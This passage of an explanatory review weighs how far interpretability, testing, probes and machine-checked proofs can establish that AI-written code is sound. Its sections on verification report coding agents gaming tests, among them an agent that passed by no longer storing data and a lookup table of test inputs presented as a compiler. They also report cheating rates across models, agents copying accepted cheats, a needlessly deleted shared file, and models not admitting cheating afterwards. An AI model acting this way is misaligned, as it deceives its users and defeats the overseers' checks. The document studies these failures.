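Partial understanding of a model cannot establish that something is absent from it. Podcast host Robert Wiblin's summary of a 2025 interview with Nanda describes the more modest hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and relying on other techniques for the rest. That could be enough to catch a common fault, but a rare and well-hidden plan might be in the part that nobody has interpreted. Only something close to a full explanation of the model could rule out such a plan. Nanda accepts that his approach will not provide this guarantee, and the two camps disagree largely about whether any approach can provide it.

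Critics also worry about how the practical approach selects research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability has to compete on practical tasks with methods that need fewer resources, the work that scores well will survive whether or not it explains anything. The essay says natural language autoencoders fail at both explanation and practical monitoring, because researchers cannot trace an explanation to a part of the activation, and the thoughts they want to monitor may be inventions of the tool. A commenter on the DeepMind post added that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, so requiring results within ten years might have stopped them. Another replied that most progress comes from small practical improvements.

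Some recent results suggest that complete explanations may be closer than DeepMind's team thought. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) argues that single neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed, because a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. In open-weight models, neurons chosen without any training usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but better than keyword searches. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Goodfire goes further and claims that most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights can now be understood. Henry notes that the company bases this claim on preliminary audits and a hand-picked part of its largest model. Even if the claim is right, someone could understand most neurons individually without knowing what they compute together.

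### METR's review and the limits on outsiders

Developers also use audits and monitoring to argue that a model's overall risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases this argument on several claims, including that the company's models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The company rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous rating, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

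In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about the risk from more capable models, even if Anthropic audits them in the same way. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

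The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It contained examples, missing from the public version, that led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. A few weeks later, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the pace of research and not misalignment. Anthropic said the information could help competitors.

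The published audits have a similar weakness. A well-confirmed case shows that a behaviour occurred and that a tool helped to explain it, but because the developer chooses which cases to publish, it does not show how often the tool found nothing or gave misleading results. The comparison across 16 evaluations is more informative than a single striking transcript because it includes evaluations where the readouts showed little. But repeating it would require the weights of Opus 4.6 and private transcripts.

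Outsiders can test interpretability methods on open models, and Anthropic has released autoencoders for several of them. For closed models, Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same text and reading its activations. These might show how a language model would interpret the text, but not what the closed model computed when it acted.

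## What tests and field studies show about model-generated code

Most people who use generated code cannot read the activations of the model that wrote it, but they can test the code, attack it, and track how often someone later has to undo it. These methods require no knowledge of how the network works, though each misses certain kinds of fault.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that have been approved and added to the shared code. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By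 then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

The available measures of quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one, known as reverts, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. Since AI wrote most of the code by the end, these figures should have shown any large rise in obviously broken changes. He and colleagues treat them as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out that quality suffered.

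The company was also unusually favourable for AI use, because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new repositories. In repositories created before 2022, the gain in output was small and not statistically significant.

### Faults that nobody reverts

A revert happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. A function that silently drops duplicates might go unnoticed for months if nobody checks the report that uses it. Security flaws can go unnoticed even longer, because the program works for every honest user. Suppose a file-sharing service returns whatever file the user names. Nobody complains until an attacker asks for `../../passwords` and receives a file from outside the shared folder.

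Rapid growth in the number of changes can also hide faults that take time to surface. He and colleagues warn that it dilutes the share of changes that are reverts. For example, if 2% of changes are bad, developers revert them six months later, and the volume of changes doubles in that time, reverts make up only about 1% of current changes, even if 2% of the new changes are also bad. They also estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times, but they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old or new code.

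### Security flaws in working applications

Researchers can find dormant flaws by attacking the program. In BaxBench, which Vero and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model writes the server side of a web application. The benchmark has 392 tasks, according to *MACGen* (2026), covering 28 kinds of application and 14 web frameworks in six programming languages. It builds each application, starts it in an isolated environment and sends it requests, some to check that it works and others to attack it. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, which is stronger evidence than a match with a rule in an automated detector like the one used with BEAVER. If an attack fails, the application may still be vulnerable to others.

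*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a run in which a model wrote all 28 applications in one framework, with no reminder about security. Of these, 26 passed their functional tests, but attacks succeeded against 9 of the 26, or about a third. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 19% to 54%.

In another run, a coding agent received written security requirements and used a different framework. Attacks succeeded against only 3 of its 19 working applications. But fewer applications worked than in the first run, so 16 were both working and secure, compared with 17 in the first run. The runs differed in more than the security requirements, so comparing them doesn't show what effect the requirements had. Neither run included applications written by people, so the results don't show whether a human programmer would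 have done better.

A model's security rate can depend heavily on the prompt, so the rate is hard to interpret without knowing what instructions the model was given. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tested the small open model Qwen3-8B on a different benchmark. When the prompt listed weaknesses that a risk analysis had picked out for the task, 94.4% of the C++ programs counted as safe. When it listed randomly chosen weaknesses, 14.1% did.

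Newer benchmarks also combine functional and security tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists several, including SusVibes, with 186 Python tasks, and Last Secure Code, with 450 tasks in seven languages and tests hidden from the model.

### Code that passes its tests and misses its purpose

A coding agent usually runs the tests itself and revises its code until they pass, so it may find a way to pass them that defeats the purpose of the task. Lorica's *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (2026) describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result passed its tests. Tests can easily miss such a change. For example, a test that writes a record and reads it straight back will pass even if the data is held only in memory and is lost when the machine restarts.

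In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or reaching the goal in a way that undermines it. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the tests cover 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

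| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of neighbouring models may be due to chance, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is not. Some scenarios don't involve writing code. In one, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. Models may also cheat at different rates in everyday work than in scenarios designed to measure cheating. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

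Users have also reported such behavior in ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, 45 of which involve tampering with tests. The complaints are unverified, and they don't show how often such behavior occurs because there is no count of the tasks that went well.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how far passing tests can overstate the quality of code. They gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests that each checked one feature. For a database, one test might join two tables and another might group rows. Hidden tests combined the features, as the specification required, for example in a query that does both.

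The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. The gap was smaller for stronger models and tended to grow with program size. More rounds of revision did not reliably help. In the most blatant case, an agent asked to write a compiler instead wrote a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs.

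Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI call the whole gap reward hacking. That probably overstates the cheating, because an agent that builds each feature in good faith but fails to make them work together would produce the same gap. Either way, someone who looked only at the visible tests would think the program was finished.

### Why optimising against a test weakens it

Passing a test is evidence that a program is correct because wrong programs usually fail. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks with its first program, and these correct programs all pass. On the other half, everything it writes is wrong, and each wrong program has a 10% chance of passing. If the agent gets one attempt per task, 91% of the programs that pass are correct.

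Now suppose the agent can make up to 20 attempts at each task and submits the first program that passes. On a task it cannot solve, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Only 53% of the passing programs are now correct, although the tests and the agent's ability have not changed.

The agent in this example does not try to cheat. Real agents also read the error messages, which helps them both fix genuine mistakes and fit the code to the tests. A loophole in the scoring makes this worse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a program that scored how well an agent found relevant code and, for one day, let it earn a perfect score by returning the entire repository.

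Hidden tests keep more of their value, but they lose it if developers repeatedly use the results to choose between candidate programs. What counts as cheating can also be unclear. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), which measures how much agents can speed up programs, found that some very large speedups came from exploiting the evaluation. It notes that engineers legitimately tune programs to the workloads they observe, and suggests checking whether a speedup survives when equivalent data replaces the test data. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) takes a stricter approach, requiring a machine-checked proof that the faster program behaves like the original.

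### What 300 passes can show

Tests that the agent has never seen still have a statistical limit. Suppose we fix a program, draw 300 test inputs independently from some distribution, and the program passes every time. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a program passes about 300 tests with no failures, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of passes, so showing with the same confidence that a program fails less than once in a million times takes about 3 million passes with no failures.

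The bound holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the tests. If the tests are lists of three whole numbers chosen at random from 1 to 1,000,000, the faulty sorting function, `sorted(set(xs))`, fails only when two of the numbers are equal, which happens about three times in a million. It would almost certainly pass all 300 tests, and the 1% bound would be correct for lists of that kind. But a teacher who used the function to sort 50 pupils' marks, each between 0 and 100, would lose some marks almost every time.

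The tests must also be independent. Three hundred small variations on one case may provide little more evidence than a single test. If the same model writes both the program and its tests, one misreading of the request can affect both. For example, a model that interprets "sort" as "sort and remove duplicates" might write a test that expects [1, 2] from [2, 1, 2].

### The comparison with human programmers

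People rely on other people's software every day without examining the programmers' brains, so it can seem unreasonable to insist on understanding a model's internals before trusting its code. This argument is strong because employers trust programmers based on their past work and on colleagues' reviews and tests of their code, and they can check generated code in the same ways. A successful attack on a program is also equally informative whether a person or a model wrote it. He and colleagues found a flat revert rate, which would earn a human programmer some trust.

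However, these checks work partly because different programmers make different mistakes. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a programmer write the same function, and each programmer has a 1% chance of including a certain flaw. If the programmers make mistakes independently, about 10 companies end up with the flaw, and more than 30 is practically impossible. If all the companies instead use one model that has a 1% chance of always making the mistake, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 have the flaw. The average is still 10 companies, but an attacker who discovers the flaw in that case could use it against all 1,000.

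Real cases lie between these extremes. The same model can write different programs for the same request, while human programmers copy code from each other and use the same libraries. Once someone has found a shared flaw, it is easier to look for elsewhere. But models that share habits are less useful as reviewers of each other's work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that adding three model judges trained on similar data may do little about a behaviour that all three reward.

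Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated without seeing another agent do so. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it cheated.

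Trust in human code also depends on other people reading it, and the volume of generated code makes this reading harder. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews.

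*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline across 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, the number of human review comments per thousand lines had fallen from its early 2024 level, to 36% of that level for AI-assisted pull requests and 46% for others. AI-assisted changes were also less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. He and colleagues found no such gap when they compared changes by the same author in the same month, so at their company human review declined for all code. Companies could merge only as much code as people have time to read, but they would give up some of the extra output.

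It is also less clear who is accountable for generated code. When a person's code fails, an employer can ask them what happened, and they have a job and a reputation to lose. When generated code fails, the blame might fall on the developer who submitted it, the reviewer who approved it or the company that sold the model. Asking the model what happened is not reliable. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AISI, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When questioned afterwards, models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time, though AISI notes that some may have misunderstood the rules.

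A model's good record may also not apply to its next version. Gemini 4 Neon cheated far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash in Gray Swan's tests, but a later version could be worse, so users need new evidence for each version.

These objections show that checks designed for human programmers need to be stricter for models, for example by keeping some tests where the agent can't access them and making a named person responsible for each change. The objections do not show that people must understand a network before they can trust its code. Probing the model's internal state would add to these checks only if it caught faults that they miss.

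## Whether a model's internal state reveals faulty code

Tests and human reviewers miss some faults, which evidence from inside the network that wrote the code could help find. Researchers look for this evidence with probes, small classifiers that predict one fact from a model's activations. They give a model many programming tasks and record its activations before, while, or after it writes each program. They then run each program on tests the model has not seen, label the recording "passed" or "failed", and train the probe to predict the label for new tasks. Because the labels come from the tests, the probe can learn only what the tests check.

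### A prediction before any code exists

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, June 2026) used activations recorded before the model wrote any code. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, attempted 444 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and its first attempt passed the tests on 40.1% of them. For each problem, Di Cicco recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, a vector of 2,560 numbers. Di Cicco then trained a linear probe on 80% of the problems, tested its predictions on the other 20%, and averaged its performance over 50 random splits.

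The usual score for such a probe is the AUC (area under the curve), also written AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen passing program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two passing programs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two failing ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the passing program scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

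Di Cicco's probe had an AUC of 0.881. Prompt length alone predicted the results with an AUC of 0.657, so the probe might have relied on length. To test this, Di Cicco fitted each of the 2,560 numbers as a straight-line function of prompt length, subtracted the fitted part and retrained the probe on what remained. The AUC fell only to 0.842. More flexible models that used only prompt length did no better than 0.657, so length explains little of the result.

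### Correctness or difficulty

Before the model writes anything, there is no program to judge, so the probe can at most estimate how likely the model is to succeed, which depends heavily on how hard the task is. Di Cicco did not adjust for difficulty, and difficulty alone can produce a high AUC. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and a model passes 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. A probe that detected only whether a task was easy would have an AUC of about 0.81, even though it would give the same score to a correct and an incorrect program for the same task.

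In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) compared similar probes with a classifier whose only input was which words appeared in the task. Both predicted whether a model would solve a LiveCodeBench task at least once in five attempts. For a Qwen coding model with 3 billion weights, the probe scored 0.91 and the word-based classifier 0.86. For a small DeepSeek model, the probe scored 0.81 and the word-based classifier 0.83. Most of what these probes predict can therefore also be predicted from the wording of the task.

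However, the probes measure more than what people find hard. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a probe predicted the model's success on competition mathematics problems better than difficulty ratings based on students' results did. A signal of how hard a task is for a given model could help decide which tasks to send to a stronger one, but it isn't evidence about a particular program.

Comparing several attempts at the same task removes the effect of task difficulty. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 448 programs that Qwen2.5-Coder wrote for 56 tasks, each of which it sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The probe's AUC was only 0.677. Using the probability that the model had assigned to its own program, which requires no probe, gave a slightly higher AUC of 0.703.

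Some of the remaining signal seems to reflect correctness. Miglani and colleagues also studied DiffuCoder, a model that revises a whole draft in steps instead of writing one token after another. They made small changes to programs, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and compared versions that passed the tests with versions that failed. The probe separated them with an AUC of 0.67 on one set of tasks and 0.69 on another. Style is unlikely to explain this result, because the programs were almost identical.

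### How far the signal carries over

A probe is useful in practice only if it works on programs unlike those in its training data. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, August 2026) tested this only on Python code, with four open models of 7 to 8 billion weights each. Some tasks were short, self-contained problems from the benchmark HumanEval, and others came from BigCodeBench, where programs must use external libraries.

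The simplest of their probes subtracts the average activation on incorrect programs from the average on correct ones. The result is a direction, and a new program scores higher the further its activation points that way. The models had to read four candidate programs for each task, and the probe succeeded if the correct one scored highest. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table gives averages over the four models and several ways of reading the activations:

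| Programs used to find the direction | Success on BigCodeBench | Success on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Other tasks from the same benchmark | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| A different set of Python problems | 35.2% | 44.4% |
| Tasks and programs written by a language model | 21.5% | 42.6% |
| Correct programs from the same benchmark and copies with one planted fault | 19.6% | 47.6% |

The last row was a surprise because Ribeiro and colleagues expected a cleaner signal from pairs of programs that differ only in the fault. An ordinary wrong program also differs from a right one in many irrelevant ways, such as variable names. They made faulty copies of correct programs using 20 kinds of edit, such as changing a plus to a minus or deleting a statement, and kept those that failed the tests. On BigCodeBench, the resulting direction distinguished new correct programs from their faulty copies with 83.3% accuracy,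 but it did worse than guessing at picking the right program from four independent attempts. Adding faulty copies with renamed variables and other harmless rewrites made almost no difference.

Part of the drop came from reading the wrong layer. When the researchers chose the layer using BigCodeBench's own candidates, the success rate rose from 19.6% to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. They conclude that distinguishing a program from a damaged copy is a different task from judging an independent attempt.

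The best way to read the activations also depended on the benchmark. Averaging over all the program's tokens worked better on BigCodeBench, while using only the last token worked better on HumanEval. Anyone using such a probe therefore has to tune it on programs like their own that have known test results. This limits the probe's value for code without good tests, where it would help most.

A probe can also help locate a fault. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, trained probes on four open models and reached an AUC of up to 0.90 on whole LiveCodeBench programs. Predicting which lines were faulty was much harder when some of the programs were correct. But when a program was known to be wrong, the fault was among the three lines the probe ranked most suspicious in 81% of cases in the best setting. Such a ranking could speed up debugging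 after a test has failed.

### Features and graphs of faulty code

A probe's score does not explain what went wrong. Sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into features, might explain more. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-2B for a feature that signals incorrect code and found one that they call a reliable error alarm because its F1 score was 0.821. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged programs that are faulty, with recall, the share of faulty programs that are flagged.

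Flagging every program as faulty would earn about the same score. The model passed only 29.9% of the tasks, so flagging everything would give a precision of about 0.70, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.82. The feature's precision was 0.703 and its recall 0.985, so it flagged almost everything. Its AUC, which can't be raised by flagging everything, was only about 0.6.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, instead built an attribution graph for each line of code and trained a classifier on properties of the graph, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected. The classifier's AUC was 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.68 for Java, while measures of the model's confidence were close to chance. When the classifier was trained on one language and tested on another, its AUC fell to between 0.53 and 0.62. A setting that caught 95% of the faulty lines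 also flagged about 80% of the sound ones. The labels came from another language model, GPT-4o, rather than from tests, so the classifier may partly have learned to predict how GPT-4o labels code rather than whether the code is faulty.

The researchers' most interesting result is the repair of one binary search. Gemma had written `high = mid` where it needed `high = mid - 1`, which can make the program loop forever. They used the graph to identify one feature, and when they set that feature to zero, the model wrote the correct line. This shows that the feature affected the output, but one success does not show how often the method would work.

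### Steering towards better code

If a direction in activation space separates good code from bad, adding it to the activations while the model writes might improve the code. This has mostly failed to make code more correct. When Miglani and colleagues pushed DiffuCoder in the "passing" direction, its pass rate fell from 43.3% to 38.8%. Pushing the other way lowered it to 29.8%. They suggest that a general signal of failure is too coarse to repair code, because failing programs need different fixes, such as a changed boundary condition or a different algorithm.

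Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature also did more harm than good. Tahimic and Cheng fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At Gemma's pass rate, that means about 28 repairs and 44 new failures per 1,000 programs. They propose steering only when an error seems likely, but this would need a much better error detector than the one they found.

Work on security has produced better results, perhaps because a vulnerability type often has a standard remedy. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026) found a direction in model activations that separates secure from insecure code, and more specific directions for problems such as memory errors. The activations often indicated a flaw even when the model wrote the insecure code. Steering the activations towards the secure side improved results on several security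 benchmarks.

The parts of a model that represent a vulnerability are not necessarily the parts that produce it. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, studied five types of vulnerability in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes on whole layers distinguished safe from vulnerable code with 71% to 87% accuracy. The researchers then switched off attention heads one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the safe version changed. A head's effect on this preference had almost no correlation with how well a probe could detect the vulnerability from that head. Steering the heads with the largest effects worked much better than steering those from which probes detected vulnerabilities best.

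Steering towards security alone made the programs less likely to work, so Yan and Yao added a second direction for correctness at a different set of heads. On average, the combination reduced the share of vulnerable programs by 26.9 percentage points and raised the share of working ones by 7.5. For one type of vulnerability, the unsafe loading of stored data, the vulnerable share fell from 64.7% to zero. These figures cover only 51 to 70 questions per type. The same automated scanner labelled the examples used to find the security direction and measured the improvement, so some of the gain may come from avoiding patterns that the scanner recognises. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026), on the safer use of cryptographic functions, notes that it is unclear whether steering for one type of vulnerability helps with others.

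### What a probe could do for reviewers

In a hypothetical example, a model writes 1,000 programs, 100 of which are faulty. A probe flags 80% of the faulty programs and 20% of the sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 260 | 30.8% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 | 2.7% |
| All programs | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

A team with time to review 260 programs would see about 26 faulty ones if it chose at random, but 80 if it reviewed the ones the probe flagged. The probe is therefore useful for triage, but it can't certify any of the other 740 programs, because 20 of them are faulty and the probe doesn't identify which.

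An AUC of 0.88 gives roughly these error rates if the scores of faulty and sound programs follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.68, close to the result for repeated attempts at the same task, catching 80 faulty programs would mean also flagging about 520 sound ones, and 5% of the unflagged programs would be faulty.

Like visible tests, a probe becomes less useful if an agent can keep rewriting a program until the probe stops flagging it. It therefore works better as a guide for reviewers than as a target for the agent.

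### Requirements missing from the prompt

Suppose two teachers send a model the same request, "Write a function that sorts these marks". One wants to keep every pupil's mark, and the other wants each different mark listed once. The model writes `sorted(set(xs))` for both, which drops duplicates. Because the prompt, weights and output are the same, the activations are the same too, apart from rounding. Any probe must therefore give both programs the same score, although the code is wrong for the first teacher and right for the second.

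Better interpretability cannot solve this, because the requirement is not in the network or its input. A probe might detect that the request is ambiguous, and the software could then prompt the user to clarify it.

The case is less clear when the prompt states the requirement but the model misreads it. The activations might still contain a sign of the mistake, especially if the probe's training data included similar mistakes. But the model may represent the wrong interpretation just as it represents a correct one. The probe's training labels can also miss the mistake. If they come from tests that contain no lists with duplicates, `sorted(set(xs))` passes, and the probe learns to treat such programs as correct.

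### From short functions to coding agents

Most of these studies use small open models that write one short program at a time. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) instead probed two open models as they worked on real software projects. They recorded 22,714 runs on 1,231 tasks, with a median of 52 steps of reading, editing and testing. The probe predicted whether the current version of the code would pass all its tests, with an AUC of up to 0.83 for one model and 0.73 for the other. It kept most of this accuracy when applied to a different set of tasks.

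Silva and colleagues also tried to predict the state of the code many steps in advance. Twenty-five steps ahead, the AUC for one model was about 0.55 on one benchmark and 0.65 on the other. They interpret this as evidence that the agents represent future programs. Task difficulty could also explain the result, since an agent working on an easy task is more likely to have passing code at any later step. An agent's activations also reflect the test results it has already read, so the probe may partly be picking up those results.

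Stronger models may be harder to probe. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' comparison, the small Qwen models solved about 15% of the LiveCodeBench tasks within five attempts, and their probes had AUCs of about 0.9. GPT-OSS-20B solved nearly 80%, and its probes had AUCs of only about 0.7. On mathematics problems, letting this model reason for longer raised its success rate from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. One possible reason is that a probe applied to the prompt cannot account for what the model works out during a long chain of reasoning. The leading closed models are even more capable, and only their developers can record their activations.

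Probes are harder to use on large programs. If a probe checks each function separately and flags 20% of the sound ones, a program with 50 sound functions will get about ten false alarms. The probe may also miss faults that arise only when functions work together, such as when one function returns a price in cents and another, perhaps written hours later, expects dollars.

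## Machine-checked proofs of model-generated code

Unlike a probe, a proof can certify that a program is correct, and it requires no access to the network that wrote the program. Computers have been able to check such proofs for decades, but writing them took so much expert work that few programs had one. Language models can now write many of these proofs.

### Trusting a program without trusting its author

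The method needs a specification, a program, a proof that the program meets the specification, and a checker. The checker is a small program that accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so it doesn't matter if whoever wrote the program or the proof was careless or dishonest.

George Necula applied this idea to untrusted software in his 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code*. Suppose an operating system lets users install filters that decide which network packets to keep. A faulty filter could overwrite the system's memory, so the system publishes a safety policy, such as "read only the packet". Each filter arrives with a proof that its machine code obeys the policy. The system works out from the code what the proof must show, checks the proof once, and runs the filter at full speed. If someone tampers with the filter before it arrives, the system rejects it unless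 the proof is still valid for the altered code, in which case the filter still obeys the policy.

In 1998, Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed a related method for compilers, which translate programs into a form closer to what the processor runs. In their method, translation validation, a separate tool tries to prove after each run that the output behaves like the source program, so nobody has to prove that the compiler is always right. The compiler can be large, faulty and frequently updated, because the tool should reject any bad translation.

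Translation validation and verified compilers both require a source program with an exact meaning. For example, the C compiler CompCert comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves only in ways the C program allows. No such theorem could cover a language model that translates the English request "sort these marks", because no mathematical definition settles whether the request allows removing duplicates. Checking each of the model's outputs is an attractive alternative to proving the model correct, but someone still has to write a formal specification and judge whether it matches the request.

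*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a possible workflow in which a model writes a program and a proof that it meets the specification, a proof assistant checks the proof, and a verified compiler produces the machine code. The user then has to trust the specification and the checker, but not the model.

The specification is easier to find when a model rewrites an existing program, for example to make it faster or to translate it from C into Rust. The original program can then serve as the specification.

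### The largest element of an array

A function that finds the largest number in an array (a list of fixed length) shows what the verifier has to check. This version is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
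{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the function's contract. If the array is not empty, the result m must be in the array and no element may exceed it. The contract needs both `ensures` lines because a function that always returned the first element would satisfy only the first line, and one that returned a number larger than every element would satisfy only the second.

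The loop runs once for each element after the first, so the verifier cannot follow every pass for arrays of every length. It relies instead on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after each pass. Here the three `invariant` lines together mean that m is the largest of the first i elements. The verifier checks three things about it:

1. The invariant holds at the start, when i is 1 and m is the first element.
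2. Each pass preserves it. Suppose m is the largest of the first i elements. If the next element is larger, the program stores it in m. If not, m is still the largest. Either way, m is now the largest of the first i + 1 elements.
3. The invariant implies the contract at the end. The loop stops when i equals the length of the array, so "the first i elements" are the whole array.

The verifier also confirms that the program never reads outside the array and that the loop ends, because the number of remaining elements falls by one on each pass.

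Suppose a model instead started with m = 0 and i = 0, a common mistake. The function would pass any test on positive numbers, but for [−3, −1] it would return 0. Dafny would reject the program without that test, because it could not prove that 0 is in the array.

### Solvers and proof assistants

Dafny sends these checks to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. For the second check, the solver looks for an array and a value of i for which the invariant holds before a pass and fails after it. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the check succeeds. If the solver stops without an answer, Dafny rejects the program, even though it may be correct.

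Users can often help the solver by adding annotations, such as invariants and intermediate facts. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges that most developers have never learned the logic needed to write annotations, and presents a tool that uses language models to suggest them. A wrong suggestion cannot make Dafny accept a faulty program, because Dafny must prove each added fact before relying on it.

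Verus works in a similar way for Rust, a language used for operating systems and other fast software. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that takes a number w from 32 to 52 and returns 2^w − 1. Its contract requires the result to be less than 2^52. The proof consists of two annotations that make Verus show, by reasoning about individual bits, that 2^w is greater than 1 and at most 2^52.

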